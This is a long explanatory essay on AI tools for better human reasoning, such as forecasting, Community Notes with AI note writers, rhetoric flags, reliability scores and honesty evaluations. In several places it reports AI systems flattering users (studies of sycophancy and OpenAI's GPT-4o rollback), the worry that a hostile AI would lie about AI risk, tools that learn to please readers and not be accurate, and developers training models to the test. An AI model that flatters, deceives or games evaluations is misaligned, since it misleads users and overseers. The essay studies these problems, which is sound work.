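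AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports 90 entries and fourteen prizes totaling $25,000. The $7,000 top prize went to Rudolf Laine, who distinguished solving a problem by searching through the options from solving it with habits shaped by past experience. He argued that much of wisdom is of the second kind. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of old text, are also products of this second process.

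David Manley, a philosopher and one of the judges, objected that inherited habits can be superstitions. He thought a wise person checks whether an old rule still makes sense. Another judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, had reservations about such abstract work because it takes a long time to affect anything. Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for a plainer proposal to build datasets that train and test skills such as spotting errors and misleading statements. Bradford Saad, also a judge, wanted more work like that. A few entrants had built something, including Maximilian Noichl, who used automated tools to map part of the literature on the philosophy of AI.

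Oscar Delaney won a runner-up prize for arguing against the contest's goal. He wrote that wise intuitions are easy to state but hard to justify, so people have to take them on faith, and that the first very powerful AI systems should instead give reasons people can check. Cotton-Barratt's definition avoids part of this objection, since avoiding large mistakes doesn't require relying on intuitions that are hard to justify. But the practical problem remains. Finnveden expects short-range forecasters to rely on rules of thumb that are hard to put into words, and if these forecasters become very accurate, people will be tempted to trust them on larger questions where nobody can check the result.

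### Objections from readers

The most common objection is that AI that reasons better is also better at everything else. One commenter on *AI for AI for Epistemics* wrote that research is largely a matter of understanding the problem and drawing the right conclusions from the evidence, so better epistemics might speed up dangerous work nearly as much as protective work. The commenter doubted, though, that the two would speed up equally. Under *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence*, a reader addressed as Wei asked about subjects with little data, such as philosophy and long-term strategy. If AI can reason well about these subjects only by learning from as few examples as people do, then achieving that could make it more capable generally.

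Finnveden accepts part of the objection, conceding in a footnote to the January list that drawing out models' abilities would also speed up AI research. He thinks the work is still worthwhile because developers could probably build dangerous systems by enlarging and adjusting existing ones, so better reasoning wouldn't much change when such systems arrive. He also advises working on forecasting and avoiding programming. Cotton-Barratt answers the objection with "Maybe!" and adds that at any level of general ability, a system's wisdom could keep up or fall behind.

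These answers are reasonable when applied to forecasting tools for ministers, but less so when applied to better reasoning in general. Forethought's later article assumes that AI systems will do more and more of the research. If they do, how well they reason could strongly affect how soon dangerous systems arrive.

Another difficulty is that an AI with bad motives would give bad advice. Finnveden replies that people might have good reason to trust current systems even if they fear future ones, or might trust AI on questions where they can check parts of the answer. But he most wants advice about how dangerous AI is, and a hostile system would have the strongest motive to lie about that.

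*AI for AI for Epistemics* also led to an argument about philosophy. One commenter, apparently the researcher Wei Dai, whose work the article mentions, thinks people can be confident of avoiding catastrophic philosophical mistakes only if they understand what philosophy is and how it makes progress. One of the article's writers replied that they were aiming for measures that improve the odds without guaranteeing success. This writer knew of no set of actions that would predictably bring high confidence of avoiding such mistakes, partly because people might ignore good philosophy, and thought slower AI development would probably help.

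The commenter then asked why the article didn't say that this approach leaves a risk of catastrophe, since the head of an AI company might read it and conclude that the problem was under control. The writer answered that readers don't normally mistake a few promising measures for a complete solution, and gave an article on climate change as an example. The commenter thought this was true of climate change because most people already know the outline of the problem, but that a subject as unfamiliar as this one needed the extra sentence or two.

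## Forethought's case for building protective AI tools early

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 14 March 2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that a tool can be worth building even if the next AI model makes it obsolete, as long as people have it when they need it. This is almost the opposite of Finnveden's preference for projects whose value would last.

An *existential risk* is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that rapid AI progress is the greatest source of such risk, but that certain uses of AI would reduce it. They also claim that a determined group can speed up a chosen application, and that even a small gain in time could change the outcome. If nobody could speed up these tools, people might as well wait for them to appear.

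### Three clusters of tools

Forethought sorts the tools by which step of responding to a danger they help with. Epistemic applications, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers, help people see a danger coming and think of responses. Coordination applications, such as automated negotiators and systems for verifying treaties, help rival groups agree on a response. Risk-targeted applications help carry out the response, for example by automating research on AI safety, improving computer security or spotting a new virus before it spreads.

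In a podcast with Fin Moorhouse, Vaintrob called the risk-targeted cluster "sort of a cop-out" because it covers almost anything people working on a particular danger would like to automate. She still finds it promising, partly because builders already know who the users would be. She expects AI for medicine and for tutoring children to do good, but she left both out to prioritize tools for near-term dangers.

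### What a few months could change

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guess that people might bring an important application forward by only weeks or months if companies obviously want it, and by many months or even years if it is hard to imagine or has few paying customers. They don't claim that anyone could bring one forward by decades, and they report no measurements of such gains. In the podcast, Vaintrob argued that AI models can often do a task months before anyone turns the ability into a usable product, because there are far more products worth building than people building them.

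Delays in building AI tools matter more when AI improves quickly. For illustration, suppose AI capability doubles every four months, and a negotiating tool normally runs three months behind the best models. Closing that gap would make the tool 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable. If capability doubled only once a year, closing the same gap would make it about 1.2 times as capable.

Speeding up a protective tool matters most if the tool then arrives before the threat it addresses. Suppose AI that can help design a dangerous virus arrives in month 12, and a system for screening synthetic DNA orders is due in month 14. Bringing the screening forward by three months would put it in month 11, before the AI. If the screening were due in month 24, the same speedup would only shorten the unprotected period from twelve months to nine. The argument is strongest when the two dates are close, but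 nobody can be sure in advance which cases those are. DNA suppliers would also have to install the system, which may take longer than three months.

Delaying the virus design tool would also change the order. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, give two reasons for usually preferring to speed up the protective side. Trying to slow a technology creates conflict with people who are earnestly trying to build useful things, while nearly everyone can support a protective tool. Slowing a technology is also hard, because if one investor drops a profitable idea, another can pick it up. In the podcast, Vaintrob compared this with climate policy. She understands that governments have had a lot of success promoting clean energy, though she thinks taxing pollution also has a role.

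She also mentioned a drawback of the freedom to build without permission. If twenty teams each judge separately whether a risky tool would do more good than harm, the most optimistic team builds it, even if the other nineteen correctly decided against it.

### Four ways to speed up a tool

Forethought sets aside new learning algorithms, because they improve AI at everything. It recommends four other ways to bring a chosen application forward.

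Builders can supply data and ways of grading results. Someone who wants an AI adviser that helps officials avoid big mistakes could collect known mistakes to train it on. A good test gives developers a target and lets a model practise with automatic grading. Vaintrob suggested training AI forecasters on dated records of minor events in small towns, since a model is less likely to have learned the outcomes from its other training text. Forethought adds that the best test would improve the chosen skill without improving many others.

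*Scaffolding* means the prompts, tools and program code around an AI model that make it better at a given task. In the podcast, Vaintrob recalled a late-2023 paper by the research group Epoch, which found that scaffolding and similar work done after a model's main training could improve it as much as using 5 to 30 times the computing power in training. That figure is from memory and describes older models. Such gains can also disappear quickly, as they did with Ought's program for reading medical trials. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept this, but think the work can still be worthwhile if the gain comes at a critical time or helps produce data that outlasts the scaffolding.

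People can also influence which applications get compute. As AI systems do more of the research, progress on an application will depend increasingly on how much compute it gets. An AI company's managers could then quickly speed up work on treaty verification by giving it more compute, if someone had already persuaded them that it mattered.

The remaining obstacles have little to do with AI. A policy adviser may not be allowed to use a tool that stores confidential papers on someone else's computers, so improving the tool's privacy could matter more than making it more capable. Funders could promise to pay the maker of a fact-checker once enough people use it. Vaintrob repeatedly said she worried about adoption. She could imagine people looking back in ten years and regretting that they had started too late on changing slow institutions.

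The best way to speed up a tool depends on what is delaying it and when people will need it. If the tool lacks data, for instance, a prize for the best new test might achieve more than collecting the data directly.

### Who should do this work

Forethought recommends that "perhaps around 30%" of people working on existential risk focus on this immediately, and expects that more than half could reasonably do so later. It argues that a person who directs AI labour can get more done than one who works alone, and that builders can work in parallel, while people trying to influence policy often compete for the same few opportunities. The 30% figure covers all three clusters, including automated safety research, not just tools for better reasoning.

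Vaintrob later called it a loose number meant to give a sense of scale, and thought it implied roughly five times as many people as were then doing the work. One forum reader thought 5% was more accurate. Forethought's reasons support moving more people into this work but don't show how many, since nobody knows how many months an extra hundred people would gain.

People in other jobs can prepare too. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest keeping working notes and examples of good work for future training, and breaking work into self-contained tasks that AI could take over. They also suggest reconsidering plans that once needed too much labour, such as examining thousands of possible agreements on behalf of every possible coalition. Some current work will become pointless, which Vaintrob compared to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way.

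### When AI does the building

In 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt were mostly thinking of tools built by people. According to Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt* page, he and Finnveden published *AI for AI for Epistemics* on 1 April 2026. They ask what happens when AI systems do most of the designing, programming and testing of epistemic tools. Anyone with enough compute could then produce a strong tool quickly, so a few months spent building software by hand would give less of an advantage.

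Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect compute, trust and ground truth to become the scarce inputs. Whoever has the most money will have an advantage in getting compute. Trust matters because even an excellent tool achieves nothing if the wrong people use it and the right people don't. Developers need ground truth to tell better answers from worse ones, and without it they can't improve a tool much beyond the general good sense of its underlying model.

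Developers can ask people to judge the answers, but this becomes relatively expensive as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose a tool needs $1 million of engineering and $200,000 of expert judgements, so that the judgements make up about 17% of the cost. If AI cuts the engineering to $10,000, they make up about 95%, and a developer in a hurry has a strong reason to let another AI do the judging. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden point out that the AI judge may make errors too, and that these could grow as its successors learn from them.

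The worst result would be what they call *epistemic misalignment*, when a powerful tool steers people away from the truth and nobody can detect it. This can happen without any hostile motive. Suppose the town uses an AI to clarify arguments about fairness between farmers and households, and its developers trained it on which explanations readers found helpful. It may learn to give explanations that feel clarifying, whether or not they are accurate. A satisfied reader can't tell the difference, and neither can the developers, because they measured only satisfaction. On a larger scale, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden fear that people could hand over the future to AI systems that aren't conscious, or mistreat AI systems that are.

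Their other main worry is *trust lock-in*, in which many people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust and is hard to replace. Someone with an agenda could build a seemingly neutral adviser. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think it likelier that a mediocre tool becomes widely used early, and that commercial incentives lead its maker to have it recommend itself and play down its rivals.

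Rose Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt give a more general reason to care about early tools in *AI for epistemics*, a Forethought article published later that month. People who reason well are better at recognising what improves their reasoning, while people in a cult may cut off the relatives who could tell them something is wrong. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt think AI could push society strongly towards better or worse reasoning, though some forces would counteract this.

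The risks differ by application, and so does the work that Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden recommend:

| Application | How to check an answer | Main worry | Useful work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Wait for the event | Little at first; eventually, a trusted forecast could change the outcome | Train models on text that stops at a strict date |
| Tracking misinformation | Editorial judgement and expert knowledge | People settle on an unreliable tool | Get open tools that outsiders can audit into early use |
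| Conceptual research, such as philosophy | Almost no reliable way | Tools learn to please readers | Look for training methods that there is reason to think lead to the truth |

Forethought also wants to interest rich funders in epistemic tools and to start collecting data that takes people's time to produce, such as recordings of researchers' discussions. Small organisations with good incentives may not be able to afford the best tools, but they could publish tests of tools made by others.

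Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden recommend getting early versions into use even if they aren't yet very good, but they also fear that an early, mediocre tool will win lasting trust. They argue that some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway, and that it would be bad if only people who don't worry about lock-in competed for it. This argument is persuasive for forecasting tools, whose records anyone can check, but less so for tools that advise on disputed questions, where even a careful builder can make mistakes that no one can detect.

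### Does better reasoning also speed up dangerous AI?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think a tool's effect on the pace of AI progress depends on its application. An automated negotiator, for example, uses existing models and contributes almost nothing to AI research. It might add to the excitement that attracts investment, or draw talented people away from building stronger models, and they expect the net effect to be very small. Automated safety research could have larger side effects, since methods for automating one kind of research may help automate another. For those tools, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later.

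Forecasting and general reasoning are harder cases. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued about them with readers of his post *Anti-Slop Interventions*, which was about reducing slop, or AI output that looks good but is wrong or empty. The researcher Steve Byrnes objected that AI systems would need to form correct understandings of complicated subjects to stop producing slop, and that this ability is also the main thing they lack before they become dangerous. Work that brings useful AI a day closer would therefore bring dangerous AI a day closer too. If that trade were good enough, he wrote, safety researchers could hibernate for six months and wake up to better models.

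Another participant had in mind a rate of three to one, meaning that work that brought useful abilities forward by three days would bring dangerous ones forward by one. In the earlier example, the danger was due in month 12 and the protection in month 14. At three to one, bringing the protection forward by three months would bring the danger forward by one, so both would arrive in month 11. At Byrnes's rate of one to one, the protection would still arrive two months after the danger, and everyone would have less time to prepare.

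Demski agreed that his kind of work would probably speed up AI in general. He worried more about AI that does very well on everything people can easily test but fails suddenly on slightly different tasks, because people would keep trusting it. He compared the choice to giving a reckless teenager magic shoes that make him faster but also improve his eyesight, reactions and judgement. The shoes might take him over a cliff sooner, or let him stop at the edge. Byrnes answered that AI will have to gain this ability anyway on the way to superhuman intelligence, so getting it sooner wouldn't lengthen the dangerous period that follows.

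Byrnes's argument is the stronger one where a project trains models to reason better about everything, but it has much less force against a screening system or a treaty monitor. Demski's case also depends on AI companies listening, and he conceded that sharing almost any useful advance with them would be a bad idea if they didn't care whether their own AI thought it safe to proceed. The same condition applies to the hope in *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* that wise AI advisers would warn against letting AI improve itself out of control.

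### Will companies build the tools anyway?

A funder who pays for a forecasting tool may only displace an investor, who then puts the money into something else. Better general models may also overtake the tool, as happened to older translation software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that both effects reduce the gain. They reply that the market may take a year or two to adjust, and that funders can choose tools with few paying customers, or work that is harder to speed up because it depends on human participants or biological experiments. Data may also outlast software written around one model.

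The forum reader who preferred 5% thought politicians and businesses would pay for better predictions and negotiating tools, and wanted most of the effort to go into automating safety research. Another participant replied that the leading AI companies also have an obvious interest in safety research, so the same argument would count against prioritizing it.

The market objection seems right about forecasting in general, where Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden conceded that investors were probably already interested. It is weakest for public goods, such as independent tests of which advisers deserve trust, because the people who benefit from these tests rarely pay for them.

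### The unsolved question of good reasoning

Forethought lists AI for philosophy among its epistemic applications and warns that poor philosophical foundations could make superintelligent systems go badly wrong. In the discussion of *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Wei Dai called for progress in *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. One of the article's writers doubted that such progress would be enough if people ignored good philosophy.

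In answer to that last point, Dai said he thinks that progress in the philosophy of mathematics and science led many more people to care about doing mathematics and science well, and that understanding philosophy might similarly make people value it.

He also suggested that philosophy might not keep pace with technology by itself, because it may already have given science most of what it had to offer, such as logic, and because AI systems have more uneven abilities than people do. Skill in philosophy and in technology may have tended to go together in the past, since England produced both analytic philosophy and the Industrial Revolution. But one country is weak evidence, and Dai himself mentioned China as a counterexample, since he thinks it competes in technology without a comparable philosophical tradition.

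The way AI has improved is better evidence. A commenter on *AI for epistemics* observed that AI has gotten better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but still can't reliably judge whether a paper in an unfamiliar field is right. Another reader expected this to improve as models get better at catching their own errors. If the first commenter is right, AI companies will by default automate technology well before philosophy, which is the order Forethought wants to avoid. Its four levers would help least with philosophy, because nobody yet knows what data or test would show that an AI had become a better philosopher.

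## Sketches for judging what to trust: context notes, rhetoric flags, track records and tests of AI honesty

Many narrow questions about trust have answers that people can check, such as whether a cited study supports the sentence that cites it, whether an official kept last year's promise, or whether a chatbot changes its answer to please the person asking. Four of the five tools in Forethought's sketches for collective epistemics deal with questions like these. The fifth, provenance tracing, closely resembles the Future of Life Foundation's epistemic stack.

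### How X decides which notes to display

The context notes would extend Community Notes from X to the whole web, so their prospects depend partly on how the original works. Contributors on X propose notes and rate one another's. X then uses *bridging*, which means ranking content by whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Under a simple majority vote, the larger political camp would choose what everybody sees.

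Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method when the feature still had that name. A program searches for the numbers that best reproduce all past ratings, using this formula:

predicted rating = global mean + user intercept + note intercept + (user factor × note factor)

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The global mean reflects how readily contributors in general call notes helpful, and the user intercept reflects how generous one contributor is. The factors stand for viewpoints. Contributors who tend to agree get similar user factors, and a note that appeals mainly to them gets a factor with the same sign. The program uses no political labels, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the user factor lines up closely with left and right. The note intercept is the approval that the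 other terms don't explain. X displays a note if its intercept reaches about 0.40.

The program also penalizes large intercepts and factors. In the 2022 version, it penalized intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it attributed as much as it could to viewpoint and only the rest to the note itself.

Suppose ten people rate each of two notes about the town's water, and each note gets eight ratings of "helpful". The global mean is 0.2, every rater has average generosity, and the user factor is 0.7 for raters on one side of politics and −0.7 for those on the other. These numbers are invented, except for the 2022 penalties.

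- The eight supporters of note A are all on one side and its two opponents on the other. The program gives the note a factor of about 0.71, so viewpoint accounts for 0.7 × 0.71, or about 0.5. That leaves 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3 for each supporter and 0 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 for each opponent. The note intercept is about 0.30, and X doesn't display the note.
- Note B has five raters from each side, and four of each five approve. Viewpoint explains nothing, so the note factor is 0. That leaves 0.8 for each supporter and −0.2 for each opponent, an average of 0.6. The penalty lowers this to 0.59, and X displays the note.

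In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) describe the note's score as this kind of average, shrunk slightly towards zero. The shrinkage matters most when a note has few ratings. They criticise the method for giving careful and careless raters equal weight, which makes agreement slow to emerge.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.85 million notes in X's data up to January 2025. Of these, 7.9% had qualified for display, 4.0% had failed, and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. The paper also showed that coordinated accounts could fake agreement between the two sides, and X has since added defences.

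The formula places viewpoints on only one scale. The town's quarrel between farmers and households may have little to do with left and right, so ten farmers of mixed politics could look like a diverse panel. Both sides can also believe the same mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Still, the notes seem to do some good. In a 2022 survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues, who worked for Twitter, found that people who saw notes chosen by the formula were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites outside researchers who found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note.

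### What happened when AI wrote the notes

In September 2025, X began accepting context notes from AI systems run by outsiders. Contributors see an AI writer's notes only after its 50 most recent notes pass automatic checks. For example, at least 95% of their links must work. The writer's daily limit then rises with its success, up to 500 notes, and people still rate every note.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months, from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X, decided whether a post needed a note, and published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Contributors, 42,521 of them, gave 108,169 ratings. The AI notes reached helpful status 13.07% of the time, compared with 18.02% for the human notes.

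The comparison disadvantages the AI, because X offered it a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and fewer ratings mean a lower score. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. This suggests that the AI notes were at least as good, although so few ratings remained that hardly any notes reached the threshold.

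The AI was worse at judging when a post didn't need a note. Raters said the note wasn't needed in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Often the writer had mistaken a joke, satire or a personal opinion for a factual claim. The AI also had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where a writer may need special tools to spot a fake.

In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found that 14.1% of AI notes from February to May 2026 reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human notes. AI writers choose their posts partly by how likely a note is to succeed, so this gap doesn't show that they write better notes than humans do on the same post.

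X had also started a mixed system, in which its AI drafts a note and contributors suggest changes. Only 1.8% of these collaborative notes reached helpful status. The suggestions improved the drafts, but the median collaborative note had only five raters, and most people who rated a first version did not rate the next one. About one suggestion in twenty just objected to the use of AI.

By June 2026, the largest AI writer belonged to X. It produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, but used only 22% of contributors' ratings. Where it competed with other writers, it had the first surviving note on 60% of posts. Miller and colleagues, who built it, work for the company that owns X. They say it uses the same public interface as every other AI writer, and they have published its code.

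The design of X's note writer is close to what Forethought sketched. One model predicts which posts will earn a helpful note, others reject weak drafts, and another withdraws notes whose early ratings look bad. But X uses these predictions only to decide what to propose, while Forethought would show readers a note immediately if the prediction was good. In June, only 8% to 11% of the posts for which X's writer submitted a first note ended up with one of its notes rated helpful. If those notes had gone live on prediction alone, readers would have seen about nine that were never rated helpful for each one that was.

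Many of the nine probably just lacked ratings, since 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum a note needs to succeed. A stricter classifier could also publish fewer and better notes. But its developers need ratings to check it, and ratings would be scarcest on the small sites that a web-wide layer is meant to reach. If a local newspaper's article has 500 readers and 1% of them rate a note on it, the note gets five ratings.

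Commenters on *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026), a forum post announcing the sketches, pointed out that people had built annotation tools for the whole web many times, and that few people install browser extensions. One expected unmoderated comments to be annoying and preferred to highlight notes from people in the reader's own network. That would keep out spam but would also give up bridging, because readers would mostly see criticism from people they already agree with.

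Platforms can avoid the installation problem by adding notes themselves. Meta's *Community Notes* page says the company has introduced them on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and TikTok and Google have similar systems.

### Flagging misleading sentences

Community notes deal with fairly blatant problems. Forethought's *rhetoric highlighting* would scan everything a person reads and mark smaller problems, such as loaded language, a selective quotation or a citation that doesn't support the claim. A faint underline would mark a minor issue and a coloured highlight a more serious one. Readers could hover over a flag for a one-line explanation, click for the sources, or hide a category of flags. Writers could run the same tool on a draft.

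In the article that blames the data centre for the town's water, it might mark "experts confirm" because the one expert cited had only called for tests. To get there, the system would:

1. split the article into its explicit and implied claims
2. fetch the relevant passages from the works it cites
3. run classifiers trained on different kinds of misleading rhetoric
4. estimate how much each problem matters
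5. choose which ones to show, leaving out repetitive or unclear flags.

Forethought thinks early versions of the assessment exist and sees cost as the main obstacle. A person who takes two minutes to read a page of 20 sentences reads 600 sentences an hour. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, assessing them takes 3,000 calls and 3 million tokens. Forethought estimated that this would cost at least $1 in late 2025, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars.

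Prices in 2026 still ran from well under a dollar per million tokens for small models to $25 or more for the output of the strongest. An hour's reading, at 3 million tokens, would cost $1.50 at $0.50 per million, $15 at $5, and $75 at $25. Almost nobody would pay $15 an hour to read the news. But one page needs only 100,000 tokens, which would cost 50 cents at $5 per million, and a publisher could spread that over 1,000 readers.

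False alarms may be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose 1% of those 600 sentences are misleading, and the tool catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the rest. In an hour the reader would see about five correct flags and twelve mistaken ones, and would soon learn to ignore them all. The joke problem on X suggests that a model may be especially bad at distinguishing emotional language from manipulation, since a true warning about poisoned water ought to sound alarming.

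Forethought's suggested first products include a plugin for authors, marked-up versions of major news outlets, and a button that checks whether a paper says what a writer claims. The citation checker looks like the best place to start, because it needs to run only when somebody asks and can show the writer's claim beside the relevant passage for the user to judge. The sketch doesn't mention that a propagandist could use the plugin for authors to keep rewriting a misleading text until the tool stopped flagging it.

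### Scoring people on their record

A *reliability tracking* widget in the browser would rate public figures and organisations on their past statements and attach a warning to those with a bad record. The system would collect and date a person's statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with events, and the promises with what the person did. Users could change how the widget calculates scores and see a separate score for each type of statement. A mayor, for example, might be reliable about budgets but finish every building project a year later than promised.

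Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, which is plausible. Checking 300 claims at 2,000 tokens each takes 600,000 tokens, which costs 30 cents at $0.50 per million tokens. Checking 10,000 claims at 5,000 tokens each takes 50 million tokens, which costs $250 at $5 per million.

Vague claims, disputed facts and gaming are harder to handle. Forethought's best guesses are to average over the plausible readings of a vague claim, let users choose which sources they trust on controversial subjects, and track who deletes old statements or says only dull things. But if the farmers and the households choose different sources, the mayor gets two scores, and neither group has a reason to accept the other's.

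A short track record can also mislead. Suppose one commentator is right about 70% of predictions in the long run and another about 60%. If the widget scores 50 predictions from each, the worse one will do at least as well as the better one about one time in six. With 500 each, this would almost never happen. Splitting the record by topic shrinks the samples. Commentators also choose what to predict, so somebody who sticks to safe forecasts will look better than somebody who attempts hard ones.

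Forethought also worries that unreliable people will attack the ratings or set up rival ones, and that some will sue. It suggests starting with users who have an urgent need, such as finance firms that trade on companies' statements, or managers who want to know whose predictions to believe. These customers might pay for accuracy, but a trader who knows that a company exaggerates has good reason to keep it quiet. A public rating of technology commentators would be harder to sell but would better serve the purpose of making people more careful about what they say. Forethought would first build an automatic check for single statements and refine it until careful readers trusted the results.

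### Testing whether AI systems are honest

People increasingly ask AI systems instead of looking at web pages, so they depend on how those systems behave. *Epistemic virtue evals* would be public tests of whether AI models are well calibrated, clear, precise and unbiased, and whether they flatter or manipulate users. Users would see a regularly published ranking of the main models. Forethought expects few ordinary people to look at the ranking and intends it mainly for journalists and other opinion leaders. It also hopes developers would train their models to do well on the tests.

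Several of the tests work by changing one detail that shouldn't matter. A tester could check for loyalty to a model's developer by describing the same safety lapse twice, once at that developer and once at a rival, and comparing how harshly the model judges each. To check for flattery, the tester could ask the model to judge the same argument twice, changing which answer would please the user.

Researchers already run tests of this kind, and the results differ a good deal between models:

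- **Flattery.** In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that when a user questioned its correct answers, the assistant Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported that eleven newer models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.
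- **Political bias.** For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair taking one topic from opposite political sides. It scored the models on how evenly they treated the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97%, Grok 4 got 96%, Anthropic's own two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.
- **Calibration.** A well-calibrated model that claims 90% confidence is right nine times in ten. Phan, Gatti and colleagues asked models for a confidence with each answer in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions. The models tested at its launch got fewer than one in ten right, but their average calibration error was above 70%.

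Developers have replaced most of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. The scores still show that such tests can separate good models from bad ones. Anthropic designed the bias test and used one of its own models as the grader, which shows why Forethought wants independent tests.

Some evidence suggests that a missing test does harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much, and later admitted that none of the tests used to approve the release had measured flattery. But rankings may have less influence on ordinary users. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again, so a company that drops to the bottom of a flattery ranking might not lose any customers.

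Forethought suggests starting with one test, either for flattery or for a *pedantic mode*, in which a model avoids statements that are even ambiguously false. To test pedantic mode, a program would list every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and check each one against sources. "The plant will clean the town's water" would fail if the plant serves only half the town. A model could score well by saying almost nothing, so the ranking would also have to reward clear and thorough answers. Forethought would change the methods from time to time to make it harder for developers to train for the test instead of the virtue it measures.

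### Would cheap checking make people more honest?

Forethought hopes that public figures will mislead less once others can easily check what they say. It bases this hope on a distinction between two situations that tend to sustain themselves. In a *high-honesty equilibrium*, people frown on lies and find it worth their time to investigate suspicious claims, so honesty usually serves them best. In a *low-honesty equilibrium*, nobody expects the truth and liars suffer little, so lying is often advantageous. Forethought thinks a new technology can disrupt such an equilibrium, and that good tools at the right time could push society towards the high-honesty one.

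Suppose, with invented numbers, that a liar gains 10 points from a lie and loses 30 if exposed, for a net loss of 20. Lying then benefits the liar on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one third. If a tool raises that chance from 10% to 50%, the average result of a lie falls from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 5.

The result depends on people punishing lies. If the penalty for exposure is only 8 because supporters shrug it off, lying is still the better choice even when exposure is certain. The survey by Wojcik and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people will punish lies. The notes made people less likely to agree with a post's claim but hardly changed whether they called the post accurate. The researchers guessed that people felt the post expressed a larger truth. A politician whose supporters feel this way could be shown to be wrong without losing any votes.

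The punishment may itself depend on how common honesty is. Suppose exposure costs 40 multiplied by the share of public figures who are honest:

| Share who are honest | Cost of exposure | Lying stops paying when the chance of exposure passes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 31% |
| 40% | 16 | 63% |
| 20% | 8 | never |

On these assumptions, better checking can keep an honest society honest and tip one in the middle toward honesty, but it can't help a society where almost everybody lies until people there start caring about lies. This weakens Forethought's claim but doesn't refute it, because the countries that most need the tools may benefit least, while those in the middle could gain a lot.

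Tools that wrongly expose honest people as liars make honesty less attractive. With the original numbers, honesty is the better choice only if a liar's chance of exposure is more than 33⅓ percentage points higher than an honest person's. A tool that exposes 50% of lies but also labels 20% of true statements as lies falls short, because the difference is only 30 points. A tool that exposes only 40% of lies but wrongly accuses almost nobody would meet the threshold.

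The best evidence that some authors mind being corrected in public comes from X. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Chuai and others, which found that a displayed note raised the odds of an author deleting a misleading post by 103%. But this doesn't show that notes deter people from writing such posts, and a note that takes hours to appear may come after most readers have seen the post. Authors might also switch to statements that are true but misleading, which is one reason Forethought wants rhetoric flags as well as notes. Its account of the honest equilibrium covers mainly people who speak under their own names. Someone with an anonymous account can drop it after being exposed and open another, so they face almost no penalty for lying, however good the checking is.

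## Sketches for better decisions: personal advisers, forecasting and scenario planning

Even if the mayor of the town with the bad water trusts her information, she could make a bad decision about the treatment plant because she is tired, skimmed the engineers' report, or never asked what happens if the river floods. In early 2026, Forethought published two sets of sketches for tools to help with such decisions. The January set describes five personal advisers, and the February set describes three tools for working out what is going on and what may happen next.

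### Advice that people would endorse later

Forethought calls the personal advisers "angels-on-the-shoulder". These should all lead people to decisions they *endorse*, meaning decisions they would still approve of after time to reflect. Suppose a mayor spends an hour watching clips of a rival's gaffes. A system that measures success by viewing time would record a success, even if she called the hour a waste when asked three days later.

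An *aligned recommender system* would choose what she reads and watches by that later verdict. It would:

1. collect items from people she follows, subjects she has asked about and popular sources, paying for access where necessary
2. rate each item on several qualities, using its content and other people's reviews
3. predict what she will value, based on ratings she gave some days after seeing earlier items, what she is naturally drawn to, and occasional longer interviews
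4. adjust to requests, such as for something light or for a view she disagrees with
5. sometimes suggest that she do something else, such as take a nap.

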